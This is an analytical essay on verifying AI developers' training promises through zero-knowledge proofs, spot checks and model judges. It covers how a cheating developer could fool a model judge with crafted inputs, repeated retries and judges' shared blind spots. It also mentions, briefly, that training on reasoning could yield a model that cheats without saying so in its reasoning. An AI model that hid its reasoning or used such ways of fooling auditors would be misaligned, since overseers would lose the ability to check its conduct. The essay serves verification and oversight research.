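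Radoslavov, an attorney, goes further in *ZKAP* and proposes encoding parts of the law itself. Quantifiable duties under the EU's AI Act and its NIS2 cybersecurity directive would become polynomial constraints, the equations that a proof system checks. People would interpret the law when they write the constraints, and software would then check compliance. Human judges would still decide questions of reasonableness, proportionality and legitimate interest, and the protocol would cover demographic bias only where somebody can specify it formally. ZKAP has no working prototype and has not been independently reviewed, so it is useful mainly as one lawyer's view of which legal duties are precise enough to prove. Even for the quantifiable duties, somebody would first have to define the terms exactly, as promise A required for "training run".

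An auditor can also test the finished model instead of checking how the developer trained it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for this. The auditor chooses a measure and an acceptable range, and the developer commits to the finished weights. Only after that does the auditor choose the test data. The developer then runs the model on the data and proves the score. Because the developer has already committed to the weights, it cannot tune the model to the test.

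The measure can be any formula the parties can compute from the model's outputs. Liang and colleagues suggest the model's average error in predicting text, the difference in error between two groups of people, or a safety score on a set of prompts. A model that predicts one particular passage unusually well may have memorised it, so the same method could give evidence about the training data. The computation needed for a proof does not depend on how long training took. Proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These timings leave out some parts of a complete proof.

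This suits rules about what a model can do or tends to do, but it fits promise B poorly because the finished weights contain no record of which text the reward function was given as input.

### What it costs to prove a training run

The predicate for promise A cannot detect operations that the developer left out of its log. Ruling them out requires evidence about the training itself, and the main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce it.

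Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs need about 500,000 times as much computing as the work they prove. This is a rough calculation for running a finished model, though people have since quoted it as the overhead for training. They started from zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and assumed that one pass handles one token. Ordinary software on the same type of chip generates 668 tokens per second, which would make proving about 536,000 times slower (803 × 668).

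Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens. Dividing by 2,048 brings the ratio down to about 260, which is too low because a chip processes a block of existing text much faster than it generates new text one token at a time.

Proving time has been measured directly for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving one step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, according to Xia and colleagues. If the same ratio held for a full training run of 100 days, the proof would take about 270 years on the same hardware.

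Existing proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, as Baker and colleagues point out, which developers often treat as a trade secret. In addition, these systems work with exact integers, while AI chips use floating-point numbers and round after each operation. The proof therefore describes a slightly different computation from the one that took place. Over millions of training steps, these small differences can grow enough to produce a different model.

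### A blueprint based on spot checks

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that these problems come from the way people have built proofs so far. Their design covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It works like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a secret specification of every operation in a training step.
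2. The auditor installs network taps, passive devices that hash the data passing between servers. Without this outside record, a developer could invent consistent figures for a run that never happened.
3. During training, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step and add the hashes to a public chain.
4. Once the chain is final, the auditor reveals a random number that it committed to before training began. This number selects the steps, layers and individual values to check.
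5. The developer reruns the selected steps from stored weights. It then proves in zero knowledge that the selected values are correct and match both the chain and the taps' record.

The rerun must reproduce the original results bit for bit. Normally it would not, because rounding makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of addition, and chips vary that order from run to run. The developer therefore has to fix the order, which slows training.

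Most of the savings come from checking only 4,605 output values from each large matrix multiplication. If 1% of a multiplication's output values are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^4605, which is less than 10^-20. The proof also checks the chip's actual floating-point arithmetic, including the rounding.

A cap on operations fits easily into this scheme. Each proof carries a running total

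F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t

and shows that F(t) is still under the limit. A developer that secretly runs extra steps will exchange more data between servers than its chain accounts for, and the taps will record the difference. One that secretly doubles its training data will have to use undeclared data in half of its steps, so seven random checks would catch it with 99% probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that auditing only the cap would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million run.

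Spot checks work less well when one step is enough to break a rule. If the auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps, a single bad step has a 99% chance of being missed. This hardly matters for promise A, since going far over the limit takes many steps, but it would matter for a ban on training with a particular document.

Only one of the main cost figures comes from an experiment:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
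|---|---|---|
| Fixing the order of arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% of training time | Measurement on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised software |
| Total burden on training, 405 billion parameters | about 2–10% | Extrapolation |
| Proving one complete training step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips | Calculation from an assumed proving speed |
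| Spot checks over a whole run | $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Calculation for a suggested mix of checks |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | Estimate |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the figure from Baker and colleagues, but the two numbers measure different things. The older number is the overhead of proving a whole computation, while the newer one is the overhead for a developer whose auditor checks a small sample. Under the blueprint's own assumptions, proving one complete step costs about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget, even though each proof still samples the values within its step. The blueprint makes a good case that spot checks are affordable, but full proofs of training are still too expensive.

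Several parts of the design also remain unbuilt. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, in the chips' own arithmetic for a language model of even a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest item and say they would have to redesign the protocol if it failed. The measured slowdown applies to only one way of dividing the work among chips. Another common method splits each layer across the chips in a server, and the existing ways to make it repeatable reduce the communication speed between those chips by 64 to 89%. Even without tampering, training a model with 405 billion parameters would produce roughly 100 to 1,000 undetected hardware errors, any one of which would look the same as tampering.

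The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. These models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, chosen at runtime, so the specification could not fix in advance which operations take place. The developer would also have to commit to each routing choice and prove that it was correct.

The blueprint also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the subject of promise B. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, so the developer would have to commit to the reward function and to the random numbers used to generate each output. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with rewards that follow fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests. The specification could then contain the whole reward function and its declared inputs, and a proof could show that those inputs don't include the model's reasoning.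 Until somebody builds this extension, the closest claim to promise B within the blueprint's scope is that a run contained no reinforcement learning.

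## What a model can judge that a proof cannot state

An engineer who read a developer's training code could probably tell, without needing an equation, whether the developer was keeping promise B, the promise not to train a model against the text of its own reasoning. The developer objects to her visit because she would remember everything else she read. A language model can do some of the same reading, and the parties can erase the model afterwards.

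### A model as the trusted third party

A trusted third party is an outsider whom both sides trust with their secrets. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, Schneier points out that a human can easily play this role but would then know the secrets. He suggests giving a model questions that cryptography cannot handle, such as which of two business plans is the riskier investment. Each side could first test the model in its own laboratory for as long as it liked. In March 2025, he called the idea "mostly science fiction".

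Schneier was discussing *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, which proposes a "trusted capable model environment". Before anything runs, the parties agree on the model, the prompt, the limits on the input and the list of permitted outputs. In the simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much they own. They prompt the model to answer "first" if A, the first person's wealth, is bigger than B, the second person's, and "second" otherwise. A and B must be 32-bit integers, and the system releases only those two answers.

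The model must also be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one session to the next. The parties must fix in advance, in a way they can check, which data can enter the environment and what can leave it. The proposal describes a strict hardware version in which an open model is built into a chip. The parties would X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints, keep it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power between sessions to empty its memory. For now, the proposal relies on trusted execution environments instead.

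One of its examples is a compliance audit. A regulator wants to check that a business does not store passwords unencrypted, and the business does not want to reveal how its systems work. They agree on a model that can read the code and database but not change them, and can answer only YES or NO. Under the prompt, the model should answer YES only if the business stores private user data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. This covers more than unencrypted passwords. If the business encrypts its passwords but keeps the key in the same folder, it would pass a check for unencrypted passwords, but a competent model should still answer YES.

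The same proposal suggests using a model judge in attestation. The hash in an attestation means little to a verifier who is not allowed to read the code behind it. A public model could read that code during the attestation and check it against the verifier's concerns. The verifier would get what the proposal calls a "soft guarantee".

The proposal compares its method with zero-knowledge proofs roughly as follows:

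| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted capable model environment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Convincing verifiers without revealing the input | Solving imprecise or unstructured tasks over private data |
| What the parties rely on | The soundness and zero knowledge of the proof system | The capability and trustworthiness of the model |
| Communication | Can stay constant as the input grows, with no conversation | Grows in proportion to the input, in one round |
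| Computation | Grows with the circuit | One run of the model |

The proposal accepts that cryptography may be the better choice for small, well-structured calculations. Adding up the log for promise A, the cap on operations per training run, is one such calculation. A model could also get the sum wrong, and in the proposal's own test, a model did badly at checking 3-colourings.

The proposal also describes its guarantees as heuristic, and therefore weaker than those of cryptography. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because ordinary language does not always specify one mathematical function for the model to compute. The definition of soundness covers only false claims. If the wording of a rule leaves open whether a practice breaks it, then "this developer complies" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false, and the definition does not apply. Testers can still measure a false-accept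 rate, but only on cases where people have already agreed on the right answer.

Duddu and He say the proposal gives no concrete details for building such an environment. In September 2026 they described a working one, which runs models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel processor and an Nvidia chip, both in confidential mode. They tested it on text, including 1,250 reading-comprehension questions about 250 documents, but not on code.

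A circuit can encode even a run of a language model, so they overstate the limit when they argue that the need for a circuit confines cryptographic methods to conditions such as comparisons, thresholds and exact matches. The difficulty is that nobody knows how to write their question about stable angina as a function, except by pointing to a model that answers it well.

### Vague rules and large codebases

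A model judge has two advantages over a proof. It can apply a rule that nobody has stated precisely, and it can read a large codebase that nobody has translated into a circuit. An audit may need only one of these advantages.

A standard example of a vague rule is a ban on vehicles in a park, which leaves unclear whether a skateboard is a vehicle. The answer may depend on whether the ban is meant to keep out exhaust fumes, in which case skateboards are harmless, or to protect pedestrians, in which case they may not be. According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), leading models agree with human readers to some extent on questions like this, but can still give implausible answers when they must choose between yes and no. This is a good reason to include "cannot tell" among the permitted verdicts.

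*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented AI systems, such as one that scores applicants for credit. Three people with legal training rated how likely each excerpt was to comply with one article of the Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten models then did the same. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts.

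That is impressive, although a single point can decide between passing and failing. The human ratings also show that a vague rule can lack a clear right answer. The experts' agreement score was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One credit-scoring excerpt received ratings of 1, 5 and 5.

Models can also be too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher rating than the median expert for 54% of the excerpts and a lower one for only 2%. When Marino and colleagues told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its ratings became less accurate by their other measures. Parties who choose a judge therefore also choose how strictly the rule will be applied, and they may disagree about this as much as about its wording.

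Whoever writes the prompt also has to decide how much weight to give a rule's purpose relative to its wording. Human judges tend to balance the two, but models told either to follow the law or to do justice mostly ignore whichever one the prompt leaves out.

Promise B is vague about what counts as training "against" reasoning, and Anthropic's transcript filters are a borderline case. Suppose the judge's prompt explains that the promise is meant to keep a model's written reasoning a reliable guide to its behaviour. A filter that discards transcripts with broken formatting hardly threatens that purpose, but one that discards every transcript whose reasoning mentions cheating might produce a model that cheats without mentioning it. A model judge could read a filter's code and tell which kind it is, even if nobody thought of filters when drafting the agreement. A proof would require negotiators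 to write a clause about filters in advance, and another for each further technique that might matter.

The drawback is that the developer cannot be sure what the rule forbids until it has a verdict. If both parties have a copy of the judge, the developer can describe a filter to it and ask whether the filter is acceptable before spending millions of dollars on training. Negotiators could also run the judge on a few hundred invented cases before they sign, and replace the model or reword the prompt if either side cannot accept the answers. The judge's answers would, in effect, become part of the agreement.

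A model judge can read large codebases, which is useful even when the rule is exact. The strictest version of promise B requires that changing only the reasoning never changes the score. Almost any real reward function either meets this condition or doesn't. But a proof may require the developer to rewrite the function first, while a model can read the Python code as it is, along with the configuration files and comments that explain how the parts fit together.

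An exact rule also makes a model judge easier to test. Testers can plant violations in code they know well and count how many the judge misses. With a vague rule, they would first have to agree on which planted changes were violations.

### An audit of 21 codebases

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype that uses a model judge to audit code. A published paper plays the part of the rule, and the question is whether a codebase does what the paper describes. The prototype consists of three programs:

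1. The verifier's program has the paper but cannot see the code. It uses a language model to break a broad question into small ones that have a true-or-false answer.
2. The auditor is the model judge. It can list the files in the codebase, open one or search them all, and it does this as often as it needs to, up to a limit, before it answers.
3. The prover's program holds the code and supplies the files that the auditor requests.

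The auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a filter blocks anything else. The auditor never explains its answers to the verifier's program. The program chooses each question based on the earlier answers, then combines all the answers into an overall verdict. The system also limits the number of questions and keeps a signed transcript.

Rowstron first tried the system on his own draft and code. The draft described limits on the number of questions, but he had not yet programmed them. The system reported that the code only partially implemented the paper and identified the missing limits. He found this useful, so he kept using the system to check his code against the paper.

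The main experiment used 21 computer science papers with public code, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the model. Auditing one codebase took 20 to 85 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the model. During each audit, the verifier's program sent 23 to 54 small questions, and the auditor made 204 to 1,046 requests to the prover's program.

Rowstron then gave Gemini CLI, a coding tool, full access to each codebase and paper and had it answer the same five questions. The table shows the system's answers when it had the right paper and how many of them Gemini CLI disputed.

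| Question | Answers for 21 codebases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 0 |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 0 |
| Does the code seem complete, and is there evidence that it works? | 17 yes, 4 no | 5 |
| Is it of production or good prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 2 |
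| Does it implement all cryptography correctly? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 4 |

The expected answer to the first two questions was "yes" for every codebase, since the code came from the papers' own projects. Five of the 42 answers differed, and all five seemed correct when Rowstron checked them. One paper described Linux kernel changes that were missing from the code. Another described an Android app, but the code contained only a simulation for ordinary computers.

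Such a verdict applies only to the files the auditor has, as the unexpected answer about Sarathi-Serve, a system for running language models, shows. The audit found no good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results, because the experiment scripts were missing. But the paper says that the code for reproducing its results is in a separate branch of the project, which the auditor did not have. The verdict was right about the files it covered but could mislead someone who applied it to the whole project. Here the missing files made an honest project look worse, but in another audit a developer might benefit from leaving files out.

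Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests a partial remedy in which the auditor can request material that seems to be missing and states in its report how satisfied it is that it had good access to the data.

As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a paper picked at random from the other 20. All 42 answers to the first two questions were now "no". This rules out a judge that answers yes to every question, but the test was easy because the wrong paper usually described a completely different kind of system, and a few searches for its main components would find nothing. The difficult cases in compliance checks are those where nearly everything matches.

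The 11 disputed answers all concern the other three questions. In three of the disputes, the tool gave the same answer as the system but rejected its reasons. For one codebase, the system named the wrong main programming language and overlooked a large set of tests. Several other disputes look like false alarms by the system. The system reported faulty cryptography in NanoFlow, but the tool found no cryptography there, only ordinary random numbers used to choose a language model's next word.

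The most serious error was in the other direction. The system judged the code for StreamBox to be complete, while the tool found that the source files were empty skeletons. In its answer to the first question, the system had reported that the main components were missing and that the project might be a stub. But it carries nothing over between the five questions, so this finding did not affect its later answer. An auditor that kept its findings until the end of an audit and then erased them could avoid such contradictions and still be stateless between audits.

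The tool is an imperfect check because Rowstron also gave it the system's verdicts, which may have biased it toward agreeing with them. He did not check every answer by hand. The experiment also barely tested secrecy. His processor lacked the security hardware, so he emulated both the trusted execution environment and its attestation. The model ran on its provider's servers, which received whatever the auditor read. He calls this a significant compromise. It would probably be unacceptable to a leading AI developer, since the providers of the best models are its competitors. The design also allows for a smaller open model inside the sealed environment, but the experiment did not measure how well one would perform.

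### Finding smaller mismatches

*SciCoQA* (2026) gives models a harder version of the same task. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, mostly in AI research, from bug reports and attempts to reproduce published results. In one, the code forces two quantities into the range from 0 to 1, but the paper doesn't mention this. Each model received a paper and its code and had to list the discrepancies. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92.

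False alarms were less of a problem. On a sample of 20 papers, 88% of the discrepancies that GPT-5 reported were real, as were 95% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro reported. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider misses worse than false alarms, because a human reviewer can weed out false alarms, while a miss gives false assurance without anyone noticing. In a confidential audit, no reviewer working for the verifier may look at the files. The prover can look at them, and it has good reason to contest a false alarm but none to report a violation that the judge missed.

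Models found fewer discrepancies as the input grew longer. This matters for promise B because a large laboratory's training code is far longer than this dataset's typical codebase of about 39,000 tokens. Most models also did worst on the newest papers, which were probably not in their training data. Rowstron's codebases were all public, so the model may have seen some of them, whereas a developer's secret code would be new to any outside model.

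Models were best at noticing that the code lacked a step from the paper, which they could check by using the paper as a checklist. They were worst at noticing that the paper left out something important the code did, which required going through the code and deciding which of its many details deserved a mention.

Promise B falls somewhere between these. It helps that the judge has a specific violation to look for, but because the promise is a prohibition, the judge has to rule out that violation everywhere in the code. Rowstron's first question is mostly about whether certain components exist, and finding the right file is enough to settle that. With Promise B, an auditor that picks files by searching may never open the one file where a script passes the full transcript to the reward function.

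Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, ran newer models on the same 92 discrepancies. GPT-5.4 working alone found 54. They then divided the work among several copies of the model, some looking for code that matched the paper's claims and others looking for descriptions that matched the code. This raised the number to 69, but about a quarter of the scored reports were now false alarms.

Many of the false alarms came from copies that read too much into a vague sentence in the paper or reported trivial details of the code. So Liu and colleagues had the copies question each other about unclear claims and filter out details that did not matter to the paper. The final version found 74 of the 92, with only 6% false alarms, and processed just 7% more text than the single model.

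The same method found 69 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model. This is encouraging for confidential audits because both parties can hold a copy of an open model and run it on hardware they have agreed on, without sending files to a competitor.

Even so, the best version missed 18 of the 92 discrepancies. If a judge for promise B missed violations at the same rate, a developer that had broken the promise once would have about a 20% chance of passing. These discrepancies were mostly mistakes or simplified descriptions, not attempts to hide anything from an auditor. Forethought expects confidential monitoring by AI to be technically difficult, because the most useful versions may need very high reliability.

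## Soundness against a prover who tries to cheat

A developer that deliberately breaks promise B, the ban on training a model against its own reasoning, can choose what its violation looks like, unlike a researcher whose code departs from a paper by mistake. The developer can rewrite the code as often as it likes and needs only one version that passes. A proof system's guarantee already accounts for a prover who does this, but a model judge's score on a test set does not.

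### A maximum and an average

The soundness error ε of a proof system limits the success of the best possible cheat:

max over false claims x and cheating provers P* of Pr[the verifier accepts x from P*] ≤ ε

A false-accept rate is an average. Testers collect n sets of files that contain real violations, x₁ to xₙ, and run the judge on each:

false-accept rate = (1/n) Σ Pr[the judge passes xᵢ]

Suppose n is 1,000 and the rate is 0.1%. One judge with this rate might pass each violation once in a thousand runs, which would be excellent. Another might always catch 999 of the violations and always pass the remaining one, so a cheat who finds that one will always succeed. The formula excludes violations outside the test set, so the rate puts no limit on how often a judge passes them.

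A cheating prover does not pick its violation at random from the collection that testers use, so a bigger test set does not show how likely the judge is to miss that violation. If a judge catches 1,000 out of 1,000 violations drawn at random from a collection, testers can be about 95% confident that it misses less than 0.3% of that collection, since a judge that missed 0.3% would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). This result applies only to violations drawn at random from the same collection.

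In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe a protocol in which a person questions a language model about a claim and accepts the claim after enough checks have passed. They prove that the probability of accepting a false claim is at most a chosen value, whatever the model answers. They would let another model do the checking only if somebody could limit its chance of passing a false claim for every strategy the prover might use. Good average performance is not enough, because it can hide systematic failures that a prover could exploit.

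The soundness error applies only to the claim as written, so a cheating prover who cannot forge a proof will look for a violation that the claim does not cover. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), which describes proofs about the possible behaviour of a secret system, likewise warns against confusing the soundness of the proof with the soundness of the certificate it is about.

### One task tried both ways

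Both kinds of figure exist for checking a 3-colouring, in which no edge of a graph may join two points of the same colour. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* reports a January 2025 test of Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small and fast Google model. The model received 1,000 random graphs with 5 to 25 points, each with a colouring, and had to answer YES if the colouring was valid and NO otherwise. It was right 35% of the time. Of its YES answers, 83% were correct (its precision), but it accepted only 14% of the valid colourings (its recall).

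These figures determine the false-accept rate. Let v be the share of colourings that were valid. The model correctly accepted 0.14v of all the cases. Since 17% of its YES answers were wrong, it also accepted 0.14v × 17/83 = 0.029v that it should have rejected. Its correct answers consist of the valid colourings it accepted and the invalid ones it rejected, so

0.14v + (1 − v − 0.029v) = 0.35

which gives v = 0.73. In whole numbers, the 1,000 cases divide roughly like this:

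| | Answered YES | Answered NO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid colourings | 102 | 629 | 731 |
| Invalid colourings | 21 | 248 | 269 |

The false-accept rate is 21/269, or about 8%. A program that always answered YES would have been right 73% of the time.

In the zero-knowledge protocol, the verifier opens two locked boxes per round and never sees the whole colouring. The largest graphs in the test had about 30 edges on average. If a graph with 30 edges has no valid colouring, a cheating prover passes 75 rounds with a probability of at most (29/30)^75, or about 7.9%, which is close to the model's false-accept rate. After 150 rounds the limit is 0.6%, and each further round lowers it.

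Even at 75 rounds, the proof is much harder to cheat than the model. Even the cleverest possible prover has at most a 7.9% chance of getting an invalid colouring through the proof, whereas the model's 8% error rate was measured on colourings that nobody had designed to fool it. Suppose a prover has its own copy of the model and tries one invalid colouring after another. If the model's errors are as common among these as they were in the test, the prover will need about 13 tries on average to find a colouring that the model accepts, and the chance of finding none in 50 tries is less than 2%. The prover can then submit a colouring that its copy accepted, and the cheat succeeds if the model gives the same answer again.

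Proofs that use a hash in place of a live verifier also let the prover retry in private. Unlike a model judge, though, they have parameters that designers can set to make the soundness error too small for retries to help.

The 2025 result is now out of date, and it may have understated what even that model could do. The prompt gave the colours as 1 to 3 but used 0, 1 and 2 in its example, which could explain some of the rejections. It also told the model not to produce code, though the same paper observes that the model succeeded more often when it wrote a program to check the colouring.

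A false-accept rate means little by itself, because a judge that rejects everything has a rate of zero. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) reports an older test in which GPT-4 checked 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct. It accepted 30, but only 5 of those were correct. Its false-accept rate was 6.5% (25 of the 382 incorrect colourings), slightly better than Gemini's. But it accepted only 4.2% of the correct colourings, so its approval was, if anything, a sign that a colouring was incorrect.

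Nobody seems to have repeated the colouring test with a current model, but related tests suggest that a current model would do much better. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes reasoning problems about graph colouring. Most of the best models performed strongly on these, although accuracy fell below 50% outside the top eight. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that models check the steps of hard mathematical solutions correctly more often than they produce correct steps. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small open models came within about 10% of the leading ones at judging competition proofs, and better prompts brought one of them level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This result is encouraging for a confidential audit that needs an open model, but it also means that accuracy depends on the wording of the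 prompt, which the parties would have to negotiate.

A better model would take longer to fool by trial and error. If it accepted one in 10,000 invalid colourings, the prover would need about 10,000 tries instead of 13, but a computer could still run them overnight.

### Three judges with the same blind spot

A verifier can reduce the soundness error by running more rounds. Each round uses a new random choice, so the limit on a cheating prover's chance of passing every round is the product of the limits for each round.

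More judges help in the same way only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three judges passes 8% of violations. If they err independently, all three pass 0.08³, or about 0.05%, of violations. If they have the same blind spot, all three pass the same 8%, so the second and third judges catch nothing that the first missed.

Most panels will fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of violations fool every judge, and each judge also makes independent mistakes on the rest, so that it passes 8% of violations overall. Three judges together would then pass 5.003% of violations, and a hundred judges would still pass 5%.

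Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, share their errors. Each model read 400 pairs of answers and picked the better one, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted labels. The models were 91 to 93% accurate, so each was wrong about 8% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 would mean identical errors. For two judges with the same error rate p and correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

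p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, the chance that both judges are wrong is 4.8%, compared with 0.64% if they were independent. This is consistent with the direct measurement, in which the models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. Errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's models (0.40). Mixing strong models with weak ones helped more, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. The weak models were right just 66% of the time, but if we adjust the formula for unequal error rates, a strong and a weak model are both wrong about 3.6% of the time, less often than two strong ones. However, an audit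 that requires both to approve would fail an honest developer more than a third of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same pattern in nine older models from seven model families. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

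Some of the pairs were ambiguous, so a few of these shared errors may be reasonable readings. Kohli checked this and found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Nobody has measured the correlation for compliance checks on code, and it could be higher or lower than in either experiment. Both experiments also used ordinary material. A cheating prover would aim for the blind spots that all the judges share, so the measured correlations probably make a panel look safer than it would be.

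### What the accuracy figures leave out

Model judges can agree closely with people. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models on 534 items in eight categories, such as whether an answer encourages harm or reveals personal information. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o and several open models came close to the human labels, although one person wrote all the labels. Biskupski and Kleber state that they did not study whether the judges resist malicious attacks. Their scores are averages, which are useful for choosing a judge when nobody is trying to deceive it.

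A judge that can open files, run programs and look things up can gather more evidence than one that only reads a fixed text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with plain ones and found uneven gains. It argues that extra model calls or votes count as real checking only if some step finds new evidence or tests an earlier finding. The results on shared errors support this view. A judge that runs a reward function twice, changing only the reasoning, can see whether that changes the reward, which ten more readings of the code might not reveal.

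The files an AI judge audits will often identify the company, if only because its name appears in the code, and this could also bias the judgment. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had seven models score other models' answers to 58 questions, first with the answers' authors hidden and then with them named. Naming the author made almost no difference on factual questions. On questions about the international contest over computer chips, the Chinese model GLM 5.1 gave the Indian model Sarvam M seven points more when it was named.

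That is weak evidence of a general bias. Over all 29 subjective questions, only two of the 18 combinations of judge and author showed a statistically significant shift at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Still, a state would have good reason to ask how a rival's model treats its files. Pardasani and Singh suggest that judges commit to a score before they learn the author's name. In a code audit, someone would first have to remove the names from the files. Before signing, the parties could also test the judge by giving it the same invented files under each side's name and comparing the verdicts.

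The most serious gap in the accuracy figures is that they don't account for deliberate deception. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that crafted text can mislead model judges into approving what they should reject. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) goes further and argues that sound checkers that need few resources and withstand an adversary exist only where there are formal rules, as in proof checking, program execution and games. On this view, both human raters and model judges fail under "sufficient optimization pressure". How much pressure is sufficient matters a great deal in practice, and the parties can try to limit how much a prover can apply.

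### Making the judge harder to fool

One way to limit cheating is to keep the judge's weights secret, so that the prover cannot test misleading inputs on the judge in advance. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* acknowledges that an open model lets adversaries prepare such inputs offline. But it adds that full attestation in a trusted execution environment effectively requires an open model, because outsiders must be able to check what the hardware has loaded. Secrecy would also prevent the developer from testing the judge in its own laboratory before agreeing to it, so the developer could not rule out a judge that is biased against it. Even if the verifier committed to the weights to show that it had not swapped the judge, the developer would still not know whether the judge was fair.

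Shared errors also reduce the protection gained by keeping the judge secret. At the error rate and correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, a case that one leading model gets wrong has about a 60% chance of being misjudged by another (4.8% divided by 8%). A prover without access to the secret judge could therefore learn a lot from a public one.

Another precaution is to commit the prover to the files' contents before the questions begin. In Rowstron's prototype for auditing code, the prover's program first hashes every file and sends the list of hashes to the auditor, which is the model judge. If a file later fails to match its hash, the auditor aborts. The prover therefore cannot alter a file in response to the questions.

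This resembles the locked boxes in the colouring protocol but does not produce a similar bound. In that protocol, each random choice has a known minimum chance of exposing a cheat, whereas nobody knows the chance that a question to a model about a large codebase will expose a violation. Under promise B, the developer also knows from the day it signs what the auditor will look for, so it can prepare its files before committing to them.

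The verifier can use some of its questions to look for signs of cheating. Rowstron's auditor can also detect some forms of cheating. If the prover's program leaves a file out of its search results and the auditor later asks for that file, the auditor can tell that the search should have returned it and stop the audit with an error.

Rowstron concedes that a prover may still obtain a clean verdict it does not deserve, but argues that the attempt leaves evidence. Whatever deceived the auditor must be in the files the prover has committed to, and the prover must sign the record of the audit before the verdict is issued. He expects an audit would probably catch a cheat, but his experiments measured correctness and speed, so nobody yet knows how probable this is.

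Evidence of this kind can deter a prover only if somebody eventually looks at it. Suppose cheating brings a gain G, exposure brings a penalty L, and the chance of exposure is q. Deterrence then requires

qL > (1 − q)G

At a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain from cheating to deter it. Rowstron has courts and contracts in mind, which can impose large penalties on a company, but two rival states may have no court that both would obey. In his design, the prover also keeps the detailed record, and only the prover can decrypt it. Exposure would therefore depend on a right of appeal or some other duty to unlock the record.

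A model judge does have one advantage over a proof here, though. A forged proof leaves no evidence, but a developer that deceives a judge must either keep the deceptive material or break its duty to preserve the committed files. A better model could read the same files years later and reach a different verdict, so the developer has reason to worry about future judges too.

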